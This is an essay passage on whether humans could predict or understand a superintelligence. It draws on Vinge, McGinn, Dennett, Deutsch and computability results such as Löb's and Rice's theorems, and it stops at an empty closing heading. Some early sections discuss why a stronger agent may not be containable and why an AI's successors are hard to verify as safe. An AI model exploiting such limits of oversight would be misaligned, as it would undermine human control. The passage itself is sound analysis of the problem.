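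In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that the observer does not know, so the observer would not recognise the solution even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know how compressing and expanding a gas moves heat. The example assumes that nobody explains the sketch or runs the machine. With a few months of lessons, an able person of that time could probably have learned how it worked. Strong uncontainability therefore limits what people can recognise beforehand, but does not show that they could never follow an explanation.

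How unpredictable a stronger agent's moves are depends on how well people know the domain. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that chemists understand their subject well enough to be sure that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. People know far less about human psychology, where earlier discoveries were often surprising. Against this, he quotes the observation that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what the twentieth would do, and the question of why the present generation should be the first to have the true laws of the universe. This is a good reason for general humility, but it doesn't make every well-tested law equally doubtful.

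Results are also harder to predict when an agent has options that nobody has imagined. A chess player who knows that she will lose knows what losing involves, because the rules limit what can happen. But someone who correctly predicts that a superintelligence will cure a disease may have no idea what else it will do along the way. People trying to stop an agent from doing something can block only the methods they have thought of.

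### Approving a successor

Anyone who switches on a stronger system has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who knew how the program searched through possible games and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively. The paper's title is the term for this kind of abstract reasoning about an agent whose actions one cannot work out in advance. An AI system that rewrites its own program or builds a successor would have to reason this way too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, the outcome depends entirely on whether the original version reasoned correctly about the later ones.

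An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check the successor's actions one at a time. If it could, it would already know what the successor would do in every situation, and the successor would be no smarter. Even in a game with thirty legal moves per turn, one player's choices over forty turns can form about 10⁵⁹ sequences. A proof that the successor is safe must therefore show that, for every situation s and every action a, if the successor takes action a in situation s, then a is safe. This proof does not require predicting which action the successor will take.

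Some proofs like this are easy. Suppose a chess program's last step checks the chosen move against a list of legal moves and discards it if it isn't there. The programmer can prove, without predicting any moves, that every move the program makes will be legal. Proving safety in the real world is much harder because nobody has a list of safe actions. Soares and Fallenstein write that engineers might be able to prove that a military drone will obey certain rules of engagement, and they contrast the drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war.

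An agent can manage without a list by building a successor that acts only when it has proved that its action is safe. The original agent then knows that a safety proof exists for every action the successor takes, but it must also trust those proofs to conclude that the actions are safe. If both agents use the same formal system of logic, the original needs to know that whatever this system proves is true.

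A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits which successors an agent can approve by proof. Löb showed that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. If such a system could prove that all its own proofs are reliable, it could prove this statement when S is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are reliable. The original agent could still approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would need its own successor to use a weaker system still, and so on.

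Soares and Fallenstein hoped that reasoning with probabilities might avoid the problem, though they reported that early versions met many of the same obstacles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since made some progress, sketching basic results on when idealised agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time. Developers still approve new AI systems mainly by testing them, and tests cover only a sample of what a system might do.

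## The argument from animals and from the limits of human concepts

A stronger agent's moves can be impossible to predict and still make sense once somebody explains them. People who think a superintelligence would remain baffling even after explaining itself have relied mostly on a comparison with animals.

Vinge has used several. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he imagines bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. Twain would understand the modern world within a day or two of hearing it explained, but no explanation would work on a goldfish. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he says that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". And in a 2008 conversation published by Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he remarks that a goldfish could not understand the interview he was giving. The argument is short:

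1. A goldfish cannot understand humans, however well anyone explains them.
2. A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to goldfish.
3. Humans therefore could not understand a superintelligence, however well it explained itself.

### What the goldfish lacks

A goldfish cannot understand people or other goldfish. As Finney said of insects, it probably has no "understanding" at all in the human sense. If goldfish understood each other well but could not understand humans, that would be evidence that a mind cannot understand one far above it. But goldfish show only that a creature without abstract thought understands nothing, which is a poor guide to what a creature with abstract thought can understand.

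The comparison works only if a superintelligence would have a capacity that humans lack as completely as goldfish lack abstract thought, and if nobody could follow its explanations without it. Hanson doubted this because he thought human language and reasoning were general enough for almost anything important. He added that if we were like ants to a superintelligence, the sciences of mind must have missed all the concepts that matter most.

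In *Re*, a reply to Finney on the Extropians list, Kessell-Haak (1998) thought chimpanzees a better comparison, since they have fairly complex social lives and a simple sense of self. The chimpanzee comparison is harder to dismiss than the goldfish one because a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans do particle physics while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If a fairly small biological change once made that much difference, another might too. But this is a single case, and culture accounts for much of the gap, since a human who grew up alone in a forest would not do particle physics either.

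### A thousand years as a dog

Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed to argue that speed cannot replace quality. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, and Vinge clearly expected it to reach no human insight.

The test is a little unfair to the dog, because a human who spent a thousand years alone, without language or books, might not reach much human insight either. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing. But dogs have lived with people for well over ten thousand years, and none has learned algebra.

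Vinge is therefore probably right that some differences between minds cannot be overcome with more time. If humans were to a superintelligence as dogs are to humans, a historian could study its records forever and learn nothing. The comparison with dogs shows that there is an important threshold between dogs and humans, but it does not establish whether there is another one above humans.

### What insects know about people

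Finney accepted the comparison with insects for the sake of argument. Insects do not understand things, but he argued that a butterfly's instincts amount to a model of the world, which gets it to flowers and away from predators. He thought this model handles people reasonably well, because butterflies avoid large animals and some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without predicting anything else about them. Finney suggested that humans might similarly draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave.

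This is a good reply to anyone who says that nothing about a greater mind can be foreseen, but it replaces understanding with useful prediction. An insect can flee from a hand without following an explanation of anything. Finney also concedes that the posthumans' mental life may be far beyond anything we can imagine.

The comparison is also less comforting than it sounds. Butterflies evolved their instincts about large animals over millions of years, as those with worse instincts died, and humans would have no such period to adjust to a greater intelligence. Instincts of this kind also fail when people do something new. The Rocky Mountain locust's instincts worked well enough in the 1870s for it to form swarms of trillions over the American West, but they were not adapted to farming. By the early twentieth century the species was extinct, probably because settlers had ploughed up the valleys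 where it bred.

### More than one ladder

The claim that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above goldfish depends on minds lying on a single scale, with distances that can be compared. But a Clark's nutcracker, a bird in the crow family, remembers thousands of places where it has buried seeds, which few humans could do. If minds differ along many dimensions, there may be no single distance between a human and a goldfish.

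This does not rule out superintelligence, which would be ahead of humans on nearly every dimension. But whether humans could follow a particular explanation depends on which abilities it requires, so the size of the lead does not settle the question. For example, a club player can check a chess engine's forced checkmate.

If intelligence has many dimensions, that could also make the problem worse. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn reports the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that the faculties that make people good at some intellectual tasks may make them poor at others. If so, humans could have blind spots unrelated to their place on a ladder of intelligence. This is a better reason than the goldfish comparison for expecting some truths to be beyond us, and several philosophers have developed it.

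### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky divided the questions that puzzle people into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. He thought the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the same limitation "epistemic boundedness". Fodor also held that people are born with every concept they will ever be able to express, so any thought that needs a different concept would be permanently out of reach. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, objected that Aristotle would then have had the concept of an aeroplane but never used it.

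Nagel reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that what exists does not depend on what humans can conceive. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so can never understand general relativity, even though it is still true. Beings above us might likewise know things that we can never understand. These people are a better comparison than goldfish because they can talk, reason and ask questions.

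Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, describe the evolutionary idea behind much of this pessimism, which is that brains evolved to solve practical problems in our ancestors' surroundings, not to uncover the fundamental nature of the universe. This makes limits on human understanding likely but does not show where they are, since humans discovered quantum theory even though our ancestors had no use for it.

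Colin McGinn, then at Oxford, gave the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property, and closed to a theory if they cannot extend to understanding it. A property can be real even if a type of mind is closed to it. Rats may be closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that humans can grasp, such as electrons.

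Vlerick and Boudry set strict conditions for saying that a property is beyond a mind's comprehension. The obstacle must lie in the mind itself, so what lies beyond the visible universe does not count, because nobody of any intelligence could observe it from here. The obstacle must hold in principle, so a shortage of time or money does not count. It must also be complete, so that the mind could never produce a true theory of the property.

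### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn thought that he had found a real case of closure in the mind-body problem, the question of how a brain produces conscious experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness. Otherwise the link between them would be a miracle.
2. People could look for P in two ways, by introspection or by studying the brain.
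3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences, but not with how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain consciousness.
5. Scientists can infer things they do not perceive, such as molecules, but only to explain what they do perceive. Physical causes are enough to explain everything they perceive in a brain, so they will never need to introduce P.
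6. Human minds are therefore closed to P.

McGinn also uses bats to make his case. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain gives rise to its experience of sonar, and anyone who understood that theory would have to know what the experience was like. Humans cannot know this, he says, so they could not understand the theory.

McGinn supports the claim about spatial properties by asking readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicting that they will fail. But people once found it just as hard to imagine how mere matter could be alive, and McGinn accepts that life has a natural explanation. The step about inference is weaker still, because it considers only observations of the brain. Neuroscientists can also ask people what they are experiencing and look for a theory that explains why the reports and the brain activity go together.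 That theory has to explain consciousness too, so McGinn's reason for thinking that scientists would never need P no longer applies.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to the idea that a superintelligence would understand what humans cannot. McGinn says that "a large increase in general intelligence" would not remove this limit. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A superintelligence that learned in the same way would be stumped too. To escape the limit, a mind might have to think about brains the way mathematicians think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. McGinn wonders whether God's mind works like this.

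He also suspects that the true theory of consciousness is quite simple, because consciousness evolved early, well before language. In his view, we can't solve the problem because of its type, not its complexity. If he is right, a fairly modest mind of the right kind might understand something that a far more intelligent mind of another kind could not.

### The monkey is not baffled

Dennett reviewed McGinn's book on consciousness for *The Times Literary Supplement* and called its thesis embarrassing. He agreed that some phenomena might be forever beyond human understanding, but he thought McGinn had judged consciousness to be one of them without examining the relevant science. McGinn had written that explaining consciousness would require concepts at a level between experience and physical hardware. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists were already developing such concepts by describing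 the brain in terms of something like software.

Dennett's best point is that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, or at least they can discuss it at length. Dennett therefore asked for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

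McGinn imagined a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that a gas in a sealed container exerts more pressure as it gets hotter, and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. The example is coherent, so closure of this kind is possible. Real examples are harder to find. McGinn mentions children, who often grasp a problem before they can grasp its solution, but children can outgrow this limit. A schoolchild can understand what Fermat's last theorem states, and most adults will never follow the proof. But those adults have not spent ten years studying number theory, so nobody knows how many of them are incapable of following it.

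Dennett also thought that McGinn had underestimated tools. An unaided brain probably cannot grasp long division, let alone calculus, but pencil and paper extend what people can understand, and language extends it even more. McGinn could reply that paper helps people handle complicated ideas but does not supply missing ones, just as a pencil would not help a dog understand long division. Tools therefore help most with limits of memory or complexity, which are not the limits McGinn had in mind.

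### Calculating without picturing

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn has confused two kinds of failure. People are representationally closed to some part of the world if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if it can never make intuitive sense to them, even when they have it in front of them. The two can come apart:

| | The theory makes intuitive sense | The theory never makes intuitive sense |
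|---|---|---|
| People can produce the true theory | The heart pumps blood around the body | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| People cannot produce the true theory | They are satisfied with a false one | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

Vlerick and Boudry argue that the bafflement, eeriness and spinning heads McGinn describes reflect a lack of intuitive understanding and do not show that the true theory is out of reach. History suggests that whether a theory makes intuitive sense is an unreliable guide to whether it is true. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy made sense to people for centuries but was false.

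Quantum mechanics is the best test of whether people can have a theory without an intuitive grasp of it. Suppose a physicist sends photons, or particles of light, one at a time at a half-silvered mirror, from which each photon has two equally likely routes. The routes meet at a second half-silvered mirror, with a detector on either side. When the routes are exactly the same length, one detector registers every photon, although each detector would register half of them if each photon simply took one route or the other.

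The calculation takes two lines. Physicists give each route to a detector a number called an amplitude, add the amplitudes, and square the size of the total to get the probability. At the dark detector, the amplitudes for the two routes are ½ and −½, so the total is 0. At the bright detector, they have the same sign and add up to 1. If the physicist blocks one route, the dark detector has a single amplitude of size ½ and registers a quarter of the photons instead of none.

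A student can learn this in an afternoon and get the right answer every time, but nobody can picture a single object that behaves this way. Dennett quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said of quantum physics that "nobody understands it", even though he calculated with the theory as well as anyone ever has.

A weakness of the example is that physicists agree on the calculations but still disagree about what the amplitudes represent. They may have only an excellent method of prediction, not a true account of what the photon is doing. Vlerick and Boudry allow for this by saying that people have access to the quantum world if the theory is broadly correct.

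They are also a little unfair to McGinn. His claim that scientists could never infer P is about which concepts people can form, not how they feel. But he does assume that feeling and theory go together, because he thinks that if God handed us P, we would no longer shake our heads in wonder. Quantum mechanics suggests that we might have the correct theory, use it successfully and still be baffled.

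A superintelligence's explanation could feel thoroughly strange and still let people work out why a decision was right, as the student can work out why one detector stays dark. The decision would then be comprehensible in the strict sense. Bostrom suggests that people have no realistic intuitive sense of how a radically enhanced human would think or what such a person would care about. Even if that is so, people might still understand an explanation from such a person.

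However, having a correct description of something is not enough to understand it. Someone could print out every weight in Yampolskiy's mortgage network without understanding any of its decisions. Vlerick and Boudry require a coherent web of ideas that fits the facts, which the quantum student has and the owner of the printout does not. A superintelligence would still be incomprehensible if its only accurate explanations were like the printout, even if people could read everything it wrote.

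Intuition can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that it once seemed just as absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill people. Most schoolchildren now accept both easily.

### Could people detect their own closure?

*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* raises the possibility of measuring human "cognitive space from within". People could then set aside the questions they cannot answer. Whether this is possible depends on what kind of cognitive closure humans have.

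If humans cannot conceive of a question, let alone answer it, they will not notice that they are missing anything. A monkey has no sense that its picture of the world lacks electrons. Humans' failure to notice gaps in their own understanding is therefore no evidence that there are none, and a great deal could be beyond their comprehension in this way.

If humans can understand the question but not the answer, they will notice that they are stuck, but they would be stuck in the same way on a problem that was merely hard. McGinn says that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 10 per cent chance that humans are closed to the solution of the mind-body problem, and that, if they are not, they have a 20 per cent chance of solving it in any given century. After four centuries without a solution, the probability of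 closure should rise to only about 21 per cent, whereas finding a solution would reduce it to zero.

Able thinkers have also been wrong in declaring a subject beyond human understanding. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke thought that humans could never reach the true science of matter, because our ideas of matter depend so heavily on our senses. McGinn admires the reasoning but admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong. According to Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, McGinn was still making a similar claim himself in 2000, calling the bond between mind and brain a mystery that human intelligence would never unravel.

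People can sometimes prove a limit without going beyond it. In 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. He could prove this because the rules define exactly what each tool can do. A similar proof about human thought would need an equally exact account of how people form concepts, and nobody has one. McGinn's argument depends on a rough sketch of one. Vlerick and Boudry say that a proof of closure would have to cover all possible future science, though they accept that they have not shown human minds are open to everything.

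A greater mind might provide better evidence of cognitive closure, much as humans can see what monkeys are missing. Suppose a superintelligence produced a theory of consciousness whose predictions were always right, but the best students still could not follow it after decades of lessons. Closure would then be a serious explanation, although the students could also reasonably suspect poor teaching.

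## What the theory of computation says about understanding a greater mind

Computation, unlike human concept formation, has had an exact mathematical account since 1936, when Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that can do any calculation a person can do by following rules. If thinking is a kind of computation, his results apply to every mind, however great. Some writers use them to argue that people could understand a superintelligence, and others use related results to argue that people could not.

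A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. This table, for example, adds one to a binary number, starting from its right-hand end:

- If the square holds a 1, write 0 and move one square left.
- If the square holds a 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine turns the last two digits into 0s and the next one into a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve). Harder calculations need longer tables, but each step is no harder.

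Turing showed that one machine can carry out any computation that the others can. This "universal" machine has another machine's table of rules on its tape, followed by the data, and it looks up each rule and carries it out. Apart from their finite memory, ordinary computers are universal, which is why a laptop can imitate an old games console. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on squared paper, so anyone who can look up a rule and copy a symbol is also universal, given enough paper and time.

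### The universality argument

In July 1998 Eugene Leitl told the Extropians list that he could hardly believe in a superintelligence he could understand, because then he would be its peer. Damien Sullivan (1998) replied that people can act as universal Turing machines: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He thought anyone who expects human-level AI already relies on Turing's results, and so can't easily assume that the AI will become something beyond those results.

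Sullivan expected a superintelligence to be bigger and faster than a human but understandable, eventually even in detail. He accepted that understanding might come too late to be useful, as when an old computer chip is used to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. He made an exception for cases where memory runs out, and admitted that he might not be able to prove the opposing view inconsistent.

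In his comment on Vinge that year, Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans, unlike goldfish, are on the general side. The most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He noted how much people had learned about quantum computers in a few years.

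One of his examples weakens his argument. He wrote that some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. But a program that needs every step spelled out is only following instructions. People who understood a superintelligence in that way would not see why its decisions were right.

Deutsch makes the strongest claim. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted at length in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he answers Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If they lack something else, then parts of the world can be explained only to superhumans, an idea he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". In *Beyond Reward and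 Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about anything a human can. He concludes that human brains can think whatever an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

An explanation isn't supernatural just because only some minds can follow it. Nagel's imaginary people who never develop beyond the age of nine would be wrong to think that general relativity was magic. Deutsch would presumably answer that we are universal explainers and they are not, but he has to show that this is true.

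Turing's theorem can't show that humans can understand everything, because it concerns what a machine can compute. The Deep Dish's *Book Review* calls computational universality necessary but not sufficient for explaining things, and gives a hacked Game Boy as an example of a universal computer that can't. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *David Deutsch*), Deutsch himself treats the brain's hardware and its concepts as separate questions. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons in enough detail. If he is right, an ape doesn't understand quantum theory as a physicist does because its brain runs a different program. The ape's hardware would be adequate too, so adequate hardware is no reason to think that the human program can understand everything.

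Patel put a more everyday objection to Deutsch. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that so many people could not all have defective hardware. He said they lacked the right knowledge, culture or motivation and could learn if their circumstances changed, just as some of his relatives who had to migrate learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

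That may well be true of many of them. But if we explain every failure to understand something by a lack of background or motivation, it is hard to see what evidence could count against universality. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's position to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, even though real ones differ greatly in memory and speed.

### A trillion steps by hand

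A language model with ten billion weights does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment it writes, so a few sentences totaling fifty fragments take about a trillion operations. A person could do the same calculation with pencil and paper, but at one operation a second, without sleep, it would take about 31,700 years, or almost 400 lifetimes of eighty years.

Each step would be an addition or a multiplication. At the end, the person would have exactly the sentences the model produced, but no idea why it produced them. If the sentences were in Finnish, the person might not even understand them. Deutsch's faster hardware would cut the work from 31,700 years to a second, but the person would learn no more from it.

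John Searle used a similar case, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, to argue that computers never understand anything. We don't have to accept his conclusion. The understanding may belong to the whole system of person and pencil, as one commenter suggests in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If so, universality guarantees only that a person can be one component of a system that understands, much as a single neuron can.

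A person can understand the result of a calculation that is too long to carry out by hand. Adding up all the whole numbers from one to a trillion would take 31,700 years at one addition a second. But if we pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, we get half a trillion pairs that each add up to a trillion and one, so the total is 500,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,001. Anyone who follows this argument understands the answer better than someone who did all the additions.

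People could therefore understand a superintelligence's conclusion without repeating its work if there were a shorter way to reach it and somebody showed them. Turing's theorem guarantees only that they could reach the conclusion by repeating the work.

### Memory, notes and colleagues

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. The traditional estimate, which Yampolskiy uses, is about seven, and more recent ones are closer to four. But what counts as one thing depends on what a person knows. Few people could repeat the digits 149217761945 after a single glance, but many could if they recognized them as the dates 1492, 1776 and 1945. Much of education consists of packing a page of reasoning into a single concept.

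People can write down whatever they can't hold in memory and share the work with colleagues. Hanson wrote that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, people working together face no such limit. For example, no engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part has someone who understands it, and others understand how the parts fit together.

Notes and colleagues help with problems that people can divide into parts. A reader can follow a thousand-page proof if each line depends on a few earlier results that they can look up. Something whose parts matter only in combination is much harder to understand. The hundred facts in Yampolskiy's mortgage example form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If the effect of each fact depended on all the others, a reader with every weight written down could still consider only a few at a time, and if a team divided up the weights,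 perhaps no member could see why the applicant was refused.

Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's reasoning could be broken into parts. A mind that couldn't break down its own reasoning would presumably find its mistakes hard to correct, which is some reason to expect that much of it could be broken down. But evolution has produced many systems that work even though their parts are hard to separate.

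People might also come to understand more by adding hardware to their brains. A commenter on Deutsch's argument accepted that a gradually augmented version of himself could come to understand anything, but doubted that this future self could explain it to his present self. He thought that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without knowing why he was doing it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects the artificial part of an augmented brain to grow until the biological part is superfluous. Augmentation might therefore produce someone who understands a superintelligence without making it comprehensible to anyone alive now.

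### Rice's theorem

Other theorems about computation seem to count against comprehensibility. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published one in 1953 that bears directly on knowing what an AI will do. It concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. Rice proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof builds on Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the word "fire". To find out whether some program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" only if P stops. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

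This argument does not depend on intelligence, since the new program is no more intelligent than P and has only one extra line. The theorem concerns a method that works for all programs, so it does not rule out a proof about any particular program. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) mentions software from a team coordinated by Microsoft Research that proves that some practical operating-system programs will stop. Engineers can also design a program so that a proof is easy, like the chess program that discards any move not on its list of legal ones. Developers of today's leading AI systems get little benefit from this option because they train their systems instead of designing them for proof, which is an engineering choice and not a consequence of Rice's theorem.

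People can also understand a program completely without being able to prove what it will do. Charlesworth describes a program of less than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. Any programmer could explain how it works, but proving that it never stops requires proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Deutsch holds that nobody can prove what an AGI will never think without running it. He doesn't contradict himself, because people may be able to follow a thought they could not have predicted. But his claim is stronger than Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method but not every individual proof. For example, an AGI with one terabyte of memory will never hold two terabytes of random digits in mind, and nobody has to run it to know that.

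### Proofs too long to read

If an explanation is a kind of proof, the length of the shortest possible proof matters. In 1936 Kurt Gödel compared two systems of arithmetic, the stronger of which also covers sets of numbers. He announced that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems that both systems can prove have a proof of some length k in the stronger system but no proof shorter than f(k) in the weaker one.

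A simpler example of such a "speed-up" is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in ordinary arithmetic shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", which logicians can rewrite as a statement about numbers. If it had a shorter proof, it would be false, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Assuming that arithmetic proves nothing false, the sentence is true. It can also be proved in ordinary arithmetic, by checking every shorter string of symbols and finding that none is a proof. But since the sentence is true, that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the observable universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The argument in this paragraph takes only a few lines because it assumes that arithmetic proves nothing false.

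A superintelligence that reasoned from stronger principles might likewise prove in one page something that people could prove only at impossible length. But people can adopt stronger principles too, and anyone who followed the last paragraph has done so. If the superintelligence relied on a principle that people had no reason to believe, they could check each line of its proof without seeing why the conclusion was true. Gödel's theorem does not imply that there are principles whose truth only a greater mind could recognise.

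### Strings that nobody can shorten

Yampolskiy treats explanation as a kind of compression. He argues that a useful explanation must be shorter than the whole system but keep everything relevant to the decision. He then cites a counting argument that no method can give every string of binary digits a shorter description from which someone could recover it, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings. Fewer than one in 500 strings has a description that is ten or more digits shorter.

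Strings that resist compression in this way have no pattern to exploit. A superintelligence could memorise a billion coin tosses and a person could not, but it would understand them no better, because there is nothing to understand except the list itself. A trained network, by contrast, works only because its training data contained patterns. The network might still be impossible to shorten very much, but Yampolskiy's argument doesn't establish that, because proving that some strings are incompressible doesn't show which ones are.

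Explaining a decision also takes much less than describing the system that made it. Suppose the mortgage network refuses an applicant who has no income, and would have refused whatever the other ninety-nine facts were. "No income" is a complete and accurate reason for the refusal, although it leaves out nearly the whole network. The other facts contributed to the network's calculation, as Yampolskiy would point out, but they made no difference to the result. Close decisions are harder to explain, because many small factors may have determined the result.

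He considers whether an AI might limit itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that these would not always be the best ones. The objection is fair, but how much worse the decisions would be depends on the task, and the counting argument gives no estimate.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved a more specific result about programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that computes it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

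For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence whose next digit is always the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction.

Legg also proved that any consistent formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that any predictor is this powerful. For reasonable systems, he put the limit at an n of around 1,000, which is about the amount of information in one English sentence. He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Most AI development has been experimental, though not necessarily for his reason.

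The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and hardly anyone needs one. Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some enormously complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a long random string and then continues with 0s forever. He also shows that a single short, and therefore simple, program can learn every sequence that a computer can generate in a reasonable time, though it would be hopelessly slow. The sequences that require complex predictors are so hard to compute that no superintelligence is likely to meet one.

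A complex predictor need not be hard to understand either. Legg describes a powerful one in a paragraph. It runs every program up to length n in parallel, waits until h of them have produced enough output, and predicts with one that matches the data so far. The number h is how many of those programs keep producing output forever, and almost all of the predictor's complexity is in h. Someone given the correct value of h would know exactly how the predictor worked. For large n, they could not prove the value correct, but neither could a superintelligence using the same axioms.

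### What an agent cannot prove about its equals

Charlesworth's "comprehensibility theorem" comes closest to the subject, at least in name. It concerns an agent A, which might be a person, and a program S that tries to determine whether other programs will stop. Both A and S can make mistakes. If A can correctly prove certain facts about S's answers, including whether S gives a wrong answer about each program, then A can also deduce that S lacks some of A's own ability to solve such problems.

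To see why, imagine a program called CheckMate that asks S whether CheckMate itself will stop, and then does the opposite:

- If S answers that it will stop, CheckMate runs for ever.
- If S answers that it will run for ever, CheckMate stops.
- If S never answers, CheckMate goes on waiting.

S therefore either gives a wrong answer about CheckMate or never answers. An agent that can prove which of these happens can work out what CheckMate will do, and so solve a problem that S cannot. Charlesworth points out that this informal version has a logical flaw similar to the liar paradox. His theorem avoids the flaw by requiring the agent to give its proofs in a precisely defined formal system.

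Suppose that a superintelligence is a fixed program that correctly answers every question of this kind that people can settle by proof. The theorem then implies that people cannot deduce all the required facts about it. If they could, they could find a question that they can settle and the program cannot.

It also limits what the machine could know about an exact copy of itself, so it does not distinguish greater minds from lesser ones. The requirement is extreme because it covers S's answers about every possible program, so a person who understood a thousand of the machine's decisions perfectly would still not meet it. Charlesworth used "understand" when stating the theorem in an earlier paper, but later replaced it with "deduce" for clarity. Yampolskiy cites the theorem and infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. But people explain many of their decisions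 quite well without being able to prove anything about how their brains would respond to every possible question.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, extended the idea to individual people and to any finite group of them. He concludes that either human thought is not computational or it has a blind spot about itself. Gödel had suggested something similar in 1951, but his argument assumed that human reasoners never contradict themselves. In the kind of formal system he was considering, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1. Charlesworth's argument does not require people to be consistent. This is an advantage because people can make large errors. In some experiments, a third of the participants gave estimates that were wrong by a factor of about 300.

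Charlesworth connects his theorem to understanding by relying on the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who argued in the 1970s that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Machine learning has made this test doubtful, because engineers have taught computers to recognise faces and still can't say exactly how either people or the computers do it.

### From theorems to superintelligence

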